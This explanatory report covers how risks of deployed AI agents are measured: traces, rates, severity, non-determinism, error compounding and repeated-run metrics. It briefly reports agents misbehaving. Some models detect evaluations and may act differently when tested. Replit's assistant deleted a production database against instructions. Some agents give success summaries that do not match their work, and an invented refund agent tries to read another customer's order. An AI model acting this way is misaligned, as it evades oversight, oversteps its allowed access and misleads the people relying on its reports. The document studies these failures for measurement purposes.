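# Measuring the risks of deployed AI agents: behaviour, accuracy, operations and fairness

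## What an agent does and what can be counted

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools so it can take actions over several steps. When a customer wants a refund, a chatbot explains the policy, while an agent looks up the order and sends the money. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public programming interface. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few per cent at most.

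Organisations that deploy agents track how often staff approve the agent's proposed actions, how often the agent gets a case wrong and for which customers, how often it times out, and how often it requests a tool it should not use. Each of these measures is a fraction, and each depends on what people chose to log and count.

Specialists disagree on what makes a system an agent. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a summary of a Brookings Institution workshop, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found that some definitions rely on tool use, some on the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and others on continual learning. They prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree. Tool use is the most convenient criterion for measurement because, unlike a capacity to plan, a request to use a tool leaves a record.

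### The loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and the core of it holds for agents generally. The software first assembles a text, the prompt, out of standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. It sends this to the model. The model's output is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to use an outside function: look up this order, run this command. The model cannot carry out the call itself. The surrounding software, which engineers call the scaffold or harness, does that, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message with no tool call in it. Then the run stops. (A run is one attempt by an agent at one request, from the first instruction to the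 stop.)

At every step, the model receives a record of everything that has happened so far, so a wrong lookup at step two remains in its input from steps three to thirty. When the history of a very long run exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, which the model uses for the later steps.

An agent's closing message is also a poor guide to the work it did. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the files it changed, and that its closing message may only be a question to the user. A log entry can show that the agent stopped normally even if it did nothing.

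Any number measured from this loop describes the model and the scaffold together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes this point about testing, and it applies just as much to live use. For example, if a company changes the screen on which staff approve the agent's actions, the approval rate may well change even though the model is the same.

### One run of a refund agent

This example and its figures are invented. A shop's refund agent handles 10,000 requests a month. It has three tools, which let it look up orders, issue refunds and send email. A person must approve any refund above $200. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The scaffold records the run as a trace, which is the sequence of messages, tool calls, tool results and approvals, with their times.

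| Time | What the trace records | What the shop can read off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The customer's message arrives | One more request and one more run, for the denominators |
| 2 s | Tool call: look up the order | One more tool call |
| 32 s | The order system fails to answer within 30 seconds | Operational: a timeout |
| 34 s | Tool call: the same lookup. Result: price $240, voucher $24, customer paid $216 | Operational: a retry |
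| 40 s | Tool call: look up another customer's order at the same address. The scaffold refuses | Behavioural: an out-of-scope request, attempted but not executed |
| 45 s | Tool call: refund $240. The scaffold pauses and alerts a member of staff | Behavioural: a request for approval |
| 49 s | The member of staff approves | Behavioural: an approval |
| 51 s | Result: the shop has paid out $240 | Accuracy: the right amount was $216 |
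| 54 s | Tool call: email the customer a confirmation | One more tool call |
| 57 s | Closing message; the run stops | Operational: a run of 57 seconds |

Behavioural metrics count what the agent does or tries to do, whether or not the result is right. In this run, they count one out-of-scope request and one approval. Accuracy metrics compare the result with what it should have been, which here gives an error of $24, even though a person approved it. Operational metrics cover time, cost and technical failures.

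Fairness metrics compare any of these across groups of people, so they can't be calculated from a single run or from any row of the table. To find out whether one group waits longer or gets the wrong amount more often, the shop would need many traces and a detail about each customer, such as age, region or first language, which the traces may well lack.

### What the trace leaves out

The trace records the agent's side of events. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a travel agent may report a booking in its final message when the airline's database has no reservation. Here the tool result does show a payment, but somebody has to compare the amount with the order to learn that it was wrong.

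The trace does not record harm that comes later. If the agent had wrongly turned the customer down and she had never shopped there again, the trace would still end with a polite message. If the scaffold had allowed the lookup at 40 seconds, it would have harmed the privacy of someone who never contacted the agent. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, warns that the people an AI system harms are not always its direct users.

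The trace also records only the steps the agent took. The agent could have asked for a photograph of the lamp or offered a replacement, and it might do so on another run, since a model's output varies. Tabassi and colleagues want audit trails to capture which alternatives an agent considered and why, and they list how to do this as an open research problem. Current traces contain little of this information. In the Codex example that Bolin prints, the log has a short summary of the model's reasoning next to an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

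Many logs hold less than this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft common format for agent logs, has fields for the model's name, the agent's version, the number of tokens, the type of any error, such as a timeout, and an identifier that links the messages in a conversation where the software has one. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token. Recording the messages is optional because they are likely to contain personal data. The standing instructions and tool definitions are also optional. The fields for an agent's run do not include one for a person's approval. A shop that keeps the defaults can count its timeouts and work out its token bill from the first day, but it cannot tell from those logs whether any refund was correct. This is probably part of the reason operational metrics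 are popular.

Where full traces exist, reading them changes how the totals should be interpreted. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers 6,390 traces of agents built on nine models and attempting 71 hacking exercises. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. In a table of pass rates, all of these attempts would look like a lack of skill.

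### Numerators, denominators and units

A rate has a numerator (the events of interest), a denominator (the occasions when they could have happened) and a unit in which both are counted. For agents, the usual units are tool calls, runs, requests and people, and the choice of unit can change the rate by a factor of several.

A second invented agent, a coding assistant, makes 40,000 tool calls in 2,000 runs. Twelve of the calls, or 0.03%, are out-of-scope requests. If the twelve fall in just three runs, 0.15% of runs are affected. If they fall in twelve separate runs, the share is 0.6%, but the rate per call is 0.03% in either case. A security team needs the count by run to decide how many runs to investigate, while the count by call is a better guide to how much traffic the permission system has to block. Neither count shows how many people are involved, and all twelve calls could come from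 a single user whose project keeps provoking the same behaviour.

When a request is retried, the number of runs exceeds the number of requests. Suppose 400 of the refund agent's 10,000 monthly requests time out, the scaffold starts a new run for each, and 390 of those runs finish. There are then 10,400 runs, of which 410 (3.9%) timed out, but only ten of the 10,000 requests (0.1%) went unanswered. Both rates are correct; the first measures how often runs time out, and the second how often customers get no answer.

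The denominator also determines which cases a metric covers. If 600 of the month's requests lead to a refund above $200 and staff approve 588 of them, the approval rate is 98%. This rate excludes the other 9,400 requests, which staff never saw.

Sometimes the available data determine the unit of analysis. Anthropic studied agent use through a sample of 998,481 tool calls because it has no reliable way to group the calls that reach its public interface into whole runs. Agents that make long chains of calls are therefore over-represented. A Claude model labelled the calls and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as an email to a customer. If runs averaged twenty calls and the irreversible ones were scattered at random, about 15% of runs would contain at least one. The share would be much lower if the irreversible calls were concentrated in a few runs. Data on single calls cannot show which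 of these is closer to the truth.

### From a metric to a risk

These rates do not yet measure risk, which NIST defines as a composite of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The EU AI Act defines risk in nearly the same way, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). Under both definitions, an error rate covers only the probability.

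Suppose the agent at the invented shop makes 100 wrong refunds in March, each costing $12, for an error rate of 1% and a loss of $1,200. In April it makes ten, each costing $190, so the error rate falls to 0.1% but the loss rises to $1,900. Someone tracking only the error rate would report a tenfold improvement, even though the shop lost more money.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, put both halves into one formula. A language model checks each task for breaches of a list of constraints, such as a ban on destructive operations, and grades the worst breach as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0). Then

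safety = 1 − (probability of a breach) × (average severity when there is one).

Multiplying the breach rate by severity can give the same score to agents that pose different risks. An agent that commits a low-severity breach in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that commits a high-severity breach in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1.0, which is also 0.99. Few shopkeepers would consider the two equally acceptable. The scale makes the problem worse because the gravest breach counts for only four times as much as the mildest, while *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, with most doing little damage and a few being catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because they see the danger in averaging. In one incident they cite, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production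 database despite instructions forbidding it. One deletion in a month of tool calls would not noticeably change any rate.

### Testing before release and monitoring in use

The same metric can be measured in a test or on live traffic, and each has different uses. In a test, the shop writes the cases itself and knows the right answers. In Anthropic's example of a test for a refund agent, software checks that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. The shop can run this test before every change, and no customer is harmed if the agent fails.

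In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define monitoring as any measurement made once a system is in at least partial working use, and sort the field into six categories. They give several reasons why tests cannot replace monitoring. Controlled settings leave out most of the variety of real use, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently at other times.

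Live traffic has the opposite defect. Anthropic lists ground truth about how agents perform as a benefit of monitoring and, in the same table, lists a lack of ground truth for grading as a drawback. Both are correct, because live traces show what the agent did with real customers but nobody has written down what it should have done. Accuracy is therefore easy to measure in a test and hard to measure in use. Approval rates are easier to measure in use, because a test has no tired staff with a queue of refunds to approve.

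### What studies of agents have measured

In *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025), Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues reviewed what researchers and companies choose to measure. They screened 138 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 and kept 84. For each paper they kept, they recorded which of four types of measure it used.

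| Type of measure | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Technical (task success, accuracy, speed) | 83% |
| Safety and governance | 53% |
| Human-centred (trust, usability, fit with people's work) | 30% |
| Economic (savings, return on investment) | 30% |

Only 15% of the papers combined technical and human-centred measures, and 5% followed a system over time. The general picture is believable because measuring task success is easier to automate than measuring trust. However, the sample ends in April 2025 and misses whatever companies measure privately, as the reviewers acknowledge.

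Jafari Meimandi and colleagues report technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry ones. Both figures are above the 83% for the whole sample, which is impossible if the two groups make up that sample and all three figures share a denominator. The coding is also coarse. A paper needed only one measure to earn a mark, so a single question about user satisfaction counts the same as a year-long study of how staff work with an agent. Fairness is counted under safety and governance, where a paper could qualify with a fairness audit, an analysis of failure rates or a test of resistance to attack. The 53% for that category therefore doesn't show how many of the 84 papers checked whether an agent worked equally well for different people.

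## Why the same request can lead to different runs

If the customer with the broken lamp had written a minute later, the order system might have responded at once, and the agent might have noticed the voucher and refunded $216 instead of $240. An agent is non-deterministic if it can behave differently from run to run on the same request. Its runs are also path-dependent, which means that what the agent does at one step changes what the model receives at every later step. A small difference caused by non-determinism can therefore lead to a different refund.

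### Random sampling

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If a token has score z and the temperature is T, its probability is proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. At temperature 0 the software skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score.

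Runs differ even at temperature 0, when nothing is drawn at random, so sampling is not the only source of variation. If it were, runs would be easy to reproduce by fixing the seed, the number that the random number generator starts from, because the same seed gives the same draws.

### Rounding and server load

Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1000, it gets 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010. A model does a vast number of such sums for each token. The rounding usually doesn't change which token scores highest, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied.

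*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that parallel hardware rarely explains why the order changes between two identical requests. Engineers often blamed this hardware because its many processor cores work at once and may finish in a different order each time. But the operations that generate text rarely depend on which core finishes first, and the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on one graphics processor, gives exactly the same result every time.

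A server processes requests from many users together in batches of varying size, and for speed it splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server would give the same outputs again if every user repeated the same request with the same timing, but a single user can't control what the others send or when.

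Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the engineers replaced the model's operations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

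The fix slows the server. In a separate test, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version. Two widely used programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer a deterministic mode. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025), by SGLang's developers, also names varying batch size as the largest source of non-determinism. vLLM's mode is optional, still in beta and may slow the server, according to its documentation page *Batch Invariance*. A company that rents its model over the internet can use such a mode only if the provider switches it on.

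### Changing tools, data and versions

An agent's runs also vary for reasons that don't affect a chatbot without tools. The order system may time out on one run and respond on the next. A web search may return different pages, another customer may buy the last lamp, or the person the agent is talking to may word a reply differently. Each of these changes the text the model receives, so even a deterministic model could produce different output.

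The agent itself can also change without anyone telling the people who monitor its metrics. A provider may point a model's name at a newer version, or the shop's own engineers may reword the standing instructions or shorten a tool's output. Unless the log records the versions of both the model and the scaffold, runs from before and after the change look like runs of the same agent, and an analyst may attribute the difference to chance.

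### What 60,000 runs of coding agents showed

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest measurement of run-to-run variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which automated tests decide whether the agent's repair works. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, both at the temperature its developers suggest and at 0. They repeated each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls. The table gives the average share of problems solved, with the standard deviation across the ten repeats.

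| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Within a single combination, the best and worst of the ten repeats differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who tested an old prompt on an unlucky run and a new prompt on a lucky one could report a gain of several points even if the new prompt was no better. Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation in any of the six pairs. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 in four of them, but ten repeats give only a rough estimate, so this doesn't show that temperature 0 increases variation.

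Setting the temperature to 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, a loss of a third or more of its successes. Companies sometimes use this setting in the hope of a more dependable agent, but this model's runs still varied.

The largest difference in the table comes from the scaffold, not from chance. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. Few updates to a live scaffold would change as much as replacing it, but the gap shows how much an agent's behaviour can depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

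Averaging a score over 500 problems also hides most of the variation that a single user would see, because good and bad luck on different problems cancel out. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that five attempts would solve 52.9% of the problems at least once but only 15.5% every time. The agent would therefore solve about 37% of the problems in some attempts and fail them in others.

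All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of them solved under two thirds of the problems. The closed models that many companies rent are stronger, and a model that nearly always succeeds can vary less between runs, so we can't assume the exact spreads apply to them. But repeated runs of closed models also differed widely in the computer-use experiments described below.

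### How a small difference grows

Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two runs of the same problem typically first differ within the first 1% of the run. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first differing token was the fifth at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0, so turning sampling off delayed the split by about a sentence or two.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. Both runs produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while the second searched the whole directory. The first inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second read more of the surrounding code and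 solved the problem.

This is an example of path dependence, in which a change of wording led to a different tool call, which led to a different result. However, one case can't establish how often an early split decides the outcome. Almost all pairs of runs split early, including pairs in which both runs succeed, and many splits are harmless differences in wording, such as "Queens, New York" and "New York City". The study measured where texts diverge, but not how many of those divergences mattered.

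Longer tasks give runs more chances to diverge in ways that matter. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 106 office tasks set in 23 real business applications. Most of the tasks take an agent more than 100 steps. In one, the agent has to handle an employee's grievance across several applications. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on this task three times, resetting the applications to the same starting state each time.

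| Run | Points out of 28 | Score | What the agent completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 0.214 | Part of the work in the personnel system |
| Two | 19 | 0.679 | All the work in the personnel system, both expenses and all three follow-up tasks |
| Three | 0 | 0.000 | Nothing |

Shi and colleagues attribute differences between runs to decision points, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed action. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may have too few left for the rest of the task. They rule out the environment as a cause because they had reset it, but a reset only restores the data, and page loading times could still vary. Decision points are still the more plausible explanation for a gap between completing none of the task and completing two thirds of it.

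### Why errors do not simply compound

A common way to estimate how often long runs succeed is to multiply the success probabilities of the individual steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, a run of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. At 99% per step, a run of 50 steps succeeds with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. Runs can be this long in practice. In the 2,518 runs collected for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the average was 28 steps on one set of coding problems and 33 on a set of command-line tasks, and the longest runs reached 200.

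Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step finishes half of its runs when they are 69 steps long. At 99.9% accuracy, it finishes half of its runs when they are about 690 steps long. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step therefore lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

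The formula holds only if every step has the same chance of error, whatever happened before, and if one error always ruins the run. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions for illustration. Real agents break them in some ways that raise the true success rate and others that lower it.

**Errors cluster.** Suppose an agent makes 500 errors in 1,000 runs of 50 steps, an error rate of 1% per step. If the errors fall independently, about 395 runs contain at least one. If they come in groups of five, only 100 runs do, and the success rate is 90% instead of 61%. A task in SaaS-Bench shows how such groups arise. Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to add a company as a customer in an accounting program, but it filled in the form wrongly and added the company's contact person instead. It then attached two invoices and a payment to the wrong customer. Because of the first mistake, it failed four later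 checks and lost 10 of the task's 33 points.

Shi and colleagues nevertheless use the multiplication rule to argue that completing almost no tasks is mathematically inevitable when each has 10 to 20 checkpoints. Their own results don't fit this argument. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 43.9% of the weighted checkpoint points. If checkpoints were independent, it would pass ten in a row about 0.03% of the time, but it completed 3.8% of the tasks, a rate more than a hundred times higher. Successes are concentrated in the shorter or easier tasks.

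**Agents can recover from errors.** *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) sorted the successful runs on 36 command-line tasks by hand. In 39% to 44% of them, depending on how the agent had been trained, the agent ran into an error and then repaired it. The multiplication rule would count all of these runs as failures.

Recovery from an error seems to depend on whether something outside the model reveals it. A failed command, for example, prints a message that becomes part of the model's next input. Models correct their errors less reliably without such feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that models asked to correct their reasoning with no outside check do not reliably improve and sometimes get worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents were worse at finding and repairing their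 own errors than at recognising errors from elsewhere. The accounting program gave no error message when it created the wrong kind of customer. It displayed the expected balance of $55,000 next to the company's name, and the agent recorded a success.

An agent can also notice an error and still fail to fix it. In another SaaS-Bench task, the same model found at step 124 that it had dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March. It opened the bill to correct the date but never checked whether the change had worked. The bill still had the wrong date at the end, although the agent's closing summary gave the right one.

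**Mistakes can lead to more mistakes.** Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number attached. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs, and its accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

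To find out why, the researchers gave models a record of earlier turns with a controlled share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each turn by whether the model updated the total correctly from its previous value, so an old mistake did not automatically count as a new one. With a clean record, the largest models stayed close to perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell for both large and small models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

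The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Many current agents run on reasoning models, so the result is relevant to them, but it comes from one family of models and a toy task. It doesn't show that reasoning protects an agent whose history contains a wrong customer record. Sinha and colleagues also read published failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of them, respectively, resembled self-conditioning. These are loose estimates because they counted any failure in which earlier errors seemed to lead to repetition or bad planning.

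A later experiment tested separately whether a model makes new mistakes and whether it keeps an old one. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode off, process a ledger record by record and write a running count. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and had not corrected it 16 to 20 steps later. It still added one correctly at each step, so a metric that scores steps would find a single error, even though every count after the change was wrong. When Serval put the true count before each new message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

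Evidence on newer models is less direct. Shi and colleagues compared models that were current in spring 2026 and found that they passed checkpoints late in a task less often than early ones. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but it could also arise because late checkpoints often depend on early ones and because agents that run out of steps never reach them.

### Separating chance, unclear instructions and changing plans

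When an agent succeeds at a request on Monday and fails at the same request on Tuesday, its operator wants to know which cause to fix. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tried to separate three causes using OSWorld, a set of tasks that an agent carries out on a desktop computer by clicking and typing. They ran each task three times and counted how many the agent solved every time.

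To remove chance, researchers ran three small open models at temperature 0 on servers whose results do not depend on the batch size. The share of tasks solved on every run rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen-3VL-8B. If a deterministic model's most likely action is a bad one, it will take that action on every run.

The three runs still differed. Qwen-3VL-8B succeeded in 29.3% of single runs but solved only 16.6% of tasks in all three. These figures would have been equal if the model and the computer had both behaved identically in every run. The remaining variation presumably came from the computer, for example from whether a window had finished loading before a screenshot was taken.

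The researchers tested other changes on larger models. They altered the screen's appearance in ways irrelevant to the task and rewrote the instructions to state the success criteria explicitly. They then gave the agent a plan based on its earlier runs and refined that plan once.

| Share of tasks solved in all three runs | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
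| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a refined plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Clearer instructions helped all three models, and GPT-5 most. Some failures that look random therefore happen because the agent has to choose between reasonable readings of a vague request. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues took the added details from the script that graded the task, and real customers seldom list everything they want.

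The plans made GPT-5 more reliable, while Claude's score dropped at first and then nearly recovered. The researchers suspect this is because Claude often solved tasks by writing code, and their method for summarising runs tended to miss what the code did. The cosmetic changes lowered Claude's score by a statistically significant amount, but GPT-5's drop could have been due to chance.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the unreliability comes from each cause, such as chance or instructions, because the interventions overlap and the researchers tested determinism on different models from the other interventions. They could not have tested it on GPT-5, whose programming interface required a temperature of 1. A company using that model could try to make runs more consistent by writing clearer requests, but it could not set the temperature to 0.

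### Context sensitivity

In live traffic, two customers with the same problem rarely write the same message. An agent is context-sensitive if its behaviour changes with wording, history, stored memory or surroundings that should not matter to the task. Context sensitivity is different from non-determinism. A fully deterministic agent could give one answer to "refund please" every time and a different answer to "Refund, please" every time.

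Bjarnason and colleagues review earlier studies which found that changing a prompt's spacing, punctuation, capital letters or order of examples can shift a model's scores substantially, even though the meaning stays the same.

The conversation history also affects a run, even when it contains no errors. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) took complete instructions and revealed them piece by piece over several turns, as a user who remembers details late might. One experiment split 31 instructions into anywhere from two to eight pieces. Even with two pieces, the models' aptitude, roughly how well they do on a good run, fell slightly, and the gap between good and bad runs grew a great deal. A customer who mentions the voucher in her second message may therefore get a less predictable agent than one who mentions it in her first.

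Adding text to a prompt can make a model less accurate, even when the text is meant to help. Serval inserted a block of irrelevant operational prose before each record in the ledger task, and the count, which had never failed before, failed in all 20 runs. Adding a list of the record codes already seen made the model somewhat better at spotting duplicates, but the count again failed in all 20 runs. These results are from one small model without reasoning, and larger models may well do better. Still, they are a reason to test an agent again after adding a helpful reminder to its prompt.

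Some scaffolds store notes about a customer or a project in memory and add them to later prompts, so two people who type the same words can send the model different inputs. A wrong note from one run can also affect later runs. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes the same failure within a single run, in which later steps reuse a mistaken table or assumption as if it were correct, and the result is internally consistent but wrong.

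The agent's surroundings may also contain signs that it is being tested, such as a customer called Test User, an empty order history or tools that never fail. Rao and colleagues noted that some models have detected evaluations. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects one, its error rate will be lower in the test than with customers, and repeating the test won't reveal the difference.

To measure context sensitivity, a company has to compare how much results vary between contexts with how much they vary when it repeats the same context. If the refund agent pays the right amount in 18 of 20 runs with one wording and in 11 of 20 with a paraphrase, the wording probably matters. Had the company run each version only once and seen one success and one failure, it could not have known whether the difference came from the wording or from chance.

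### Why replaying a request does not reproduce the run

When a conventional program makes an error, an engineer can often reproduce it by entering the same input again. But if the shop sends the lamp customer's message to its agent again, the agent starts a new run instead of repeating the first. The order system may respond faster, the server will have a different load, and the first lookup will return something different because the order now has a refund on it. If the tools are live, the replay might refund her a second time.

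To reproduce the original run exactly, the shop would need the full prompt, the same model and scaffold, the same server software and type of hardware, a server mode in which batch size doesn't affect the output, the random seed, and a recording of every tool result to play back at the right moment. A shop that rents its model controls only some of these, and it may not even have the messages if it kept the default log settings.

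With a full trace, an engineer can run a more limited experiment. They can restore the text that the model received just before the $240 refund and let the agent continue from there many times, with the payment tool disconnected. This estimates how often the agent makes that mistake from that point. It works best for the next one or two steps, because once the agent makes a call that wasn't in the original run, the trace has no recorded result to return.

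A single replay is weak evidence about a complaint. If the agent gets this refund wrong in 5% of runs, one replay will show no error 95% of the time, and it would take 59 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

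## Accuracy: success rates, error rates and repeated runs

An accuracy metric can measure the result of the whole run, the individual steps, how well the agent followed its rules, or the damage its mistakes caused. The table shows four such measures for the invented run in which the shop's agent refunded $240 for a broken lamp instead of $216.

| Measure | Definition | The lamp run |
|---|---|---|
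| Task success | Whether the run left the world in the state the task required | Failure: the shop paid $24 too much |
| Step error | The share of actions that were wrong, given what the agent had seen so far | Two of five tool calls: the lookup of another customer's order and the refund |
| Policy error | Whether the agent broke a rule, whatever the result | Yes: it tried to open another customer's order |
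| Severity-weighted error | The cost or severity of all errors, divided by the number of runs | $24 |

Task success is usually all or nothing. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called Thinkingbox-Bench, in which an attempt at a business task passes only if the final database contains every required change and no others. Step errors are harder to count because one mistake can cause another. The agent's email confirming a $240 refund was wrong only because the refund was wrong, and counting it as a separate mistake would raise the step error rate from 40% to 60%. Weighting errors by severity requires a common scale. Dollars work for refunds, but it's not obvious how many dollars to assign to showing one customer another's address.

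### Right results from wrong paths

A refund of $240 would have been correct if the lamp customer had not used a voucher. An agent that always refunds the list price passes every test case without a voucher, so its success rate depends on how many voucher cases the test happens to include.

A correct result can also hide a policy error. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so nobody is harmed, but anyone who guessed a reference could gain access the same way.

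Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks graded by scripts. They then searched each trace to see whether the agent's answers came from the output of a command, a file it had read or text it had written itself. Claude Opus 5 reached its answer without any traceable computation in 1 of the 22 runs that the benchmark recorded as passes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 10 of 21. The agents may not have cheated in these runs, since a model could do a sum correctly in its reasoning and type in the result, but the score alone doesn't show whether an agent calculated a number or invented one that happened to be right.

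A run can also look fine when its result is wrong. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed something with a tool and then ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no error message. A shop that counted all such runs as completed requests would miss most of its failures.

### Two agents with the same success rate

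Two hypothetical agents each attempt 100 tasks. Agent A always succeeds on 80 of them and always fails on the other 20. Agent B succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Both have an 80% success rate.

Three metrics describe what happens when an agent repeats a task. If p is the probability that one run of a task succeeds, then:

- pass@1 is the average of p over all tasks, or the ordinary success rate.
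- pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- pass^k is the average of p^k, the probability that all k runs succeed.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

pass@k is useful when something can recognise a good attempt. A programmer can let an agent try five times and keep the version that passes the tests. The shop can't send five refunds and keep the right one, so it should care more about pass^k, which is the chance that five customers with the same problem all get the right refund. The two can be far apart for real agents. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that an agent built on GPT-5 had a pass@10 of about 78% on their desktop tasks and a pass^10 of about 36%.

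Testers don't know p exactly, so they estimate these metrics from n runs of each task, of which c succeed. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

- pass@1: c / n
- pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
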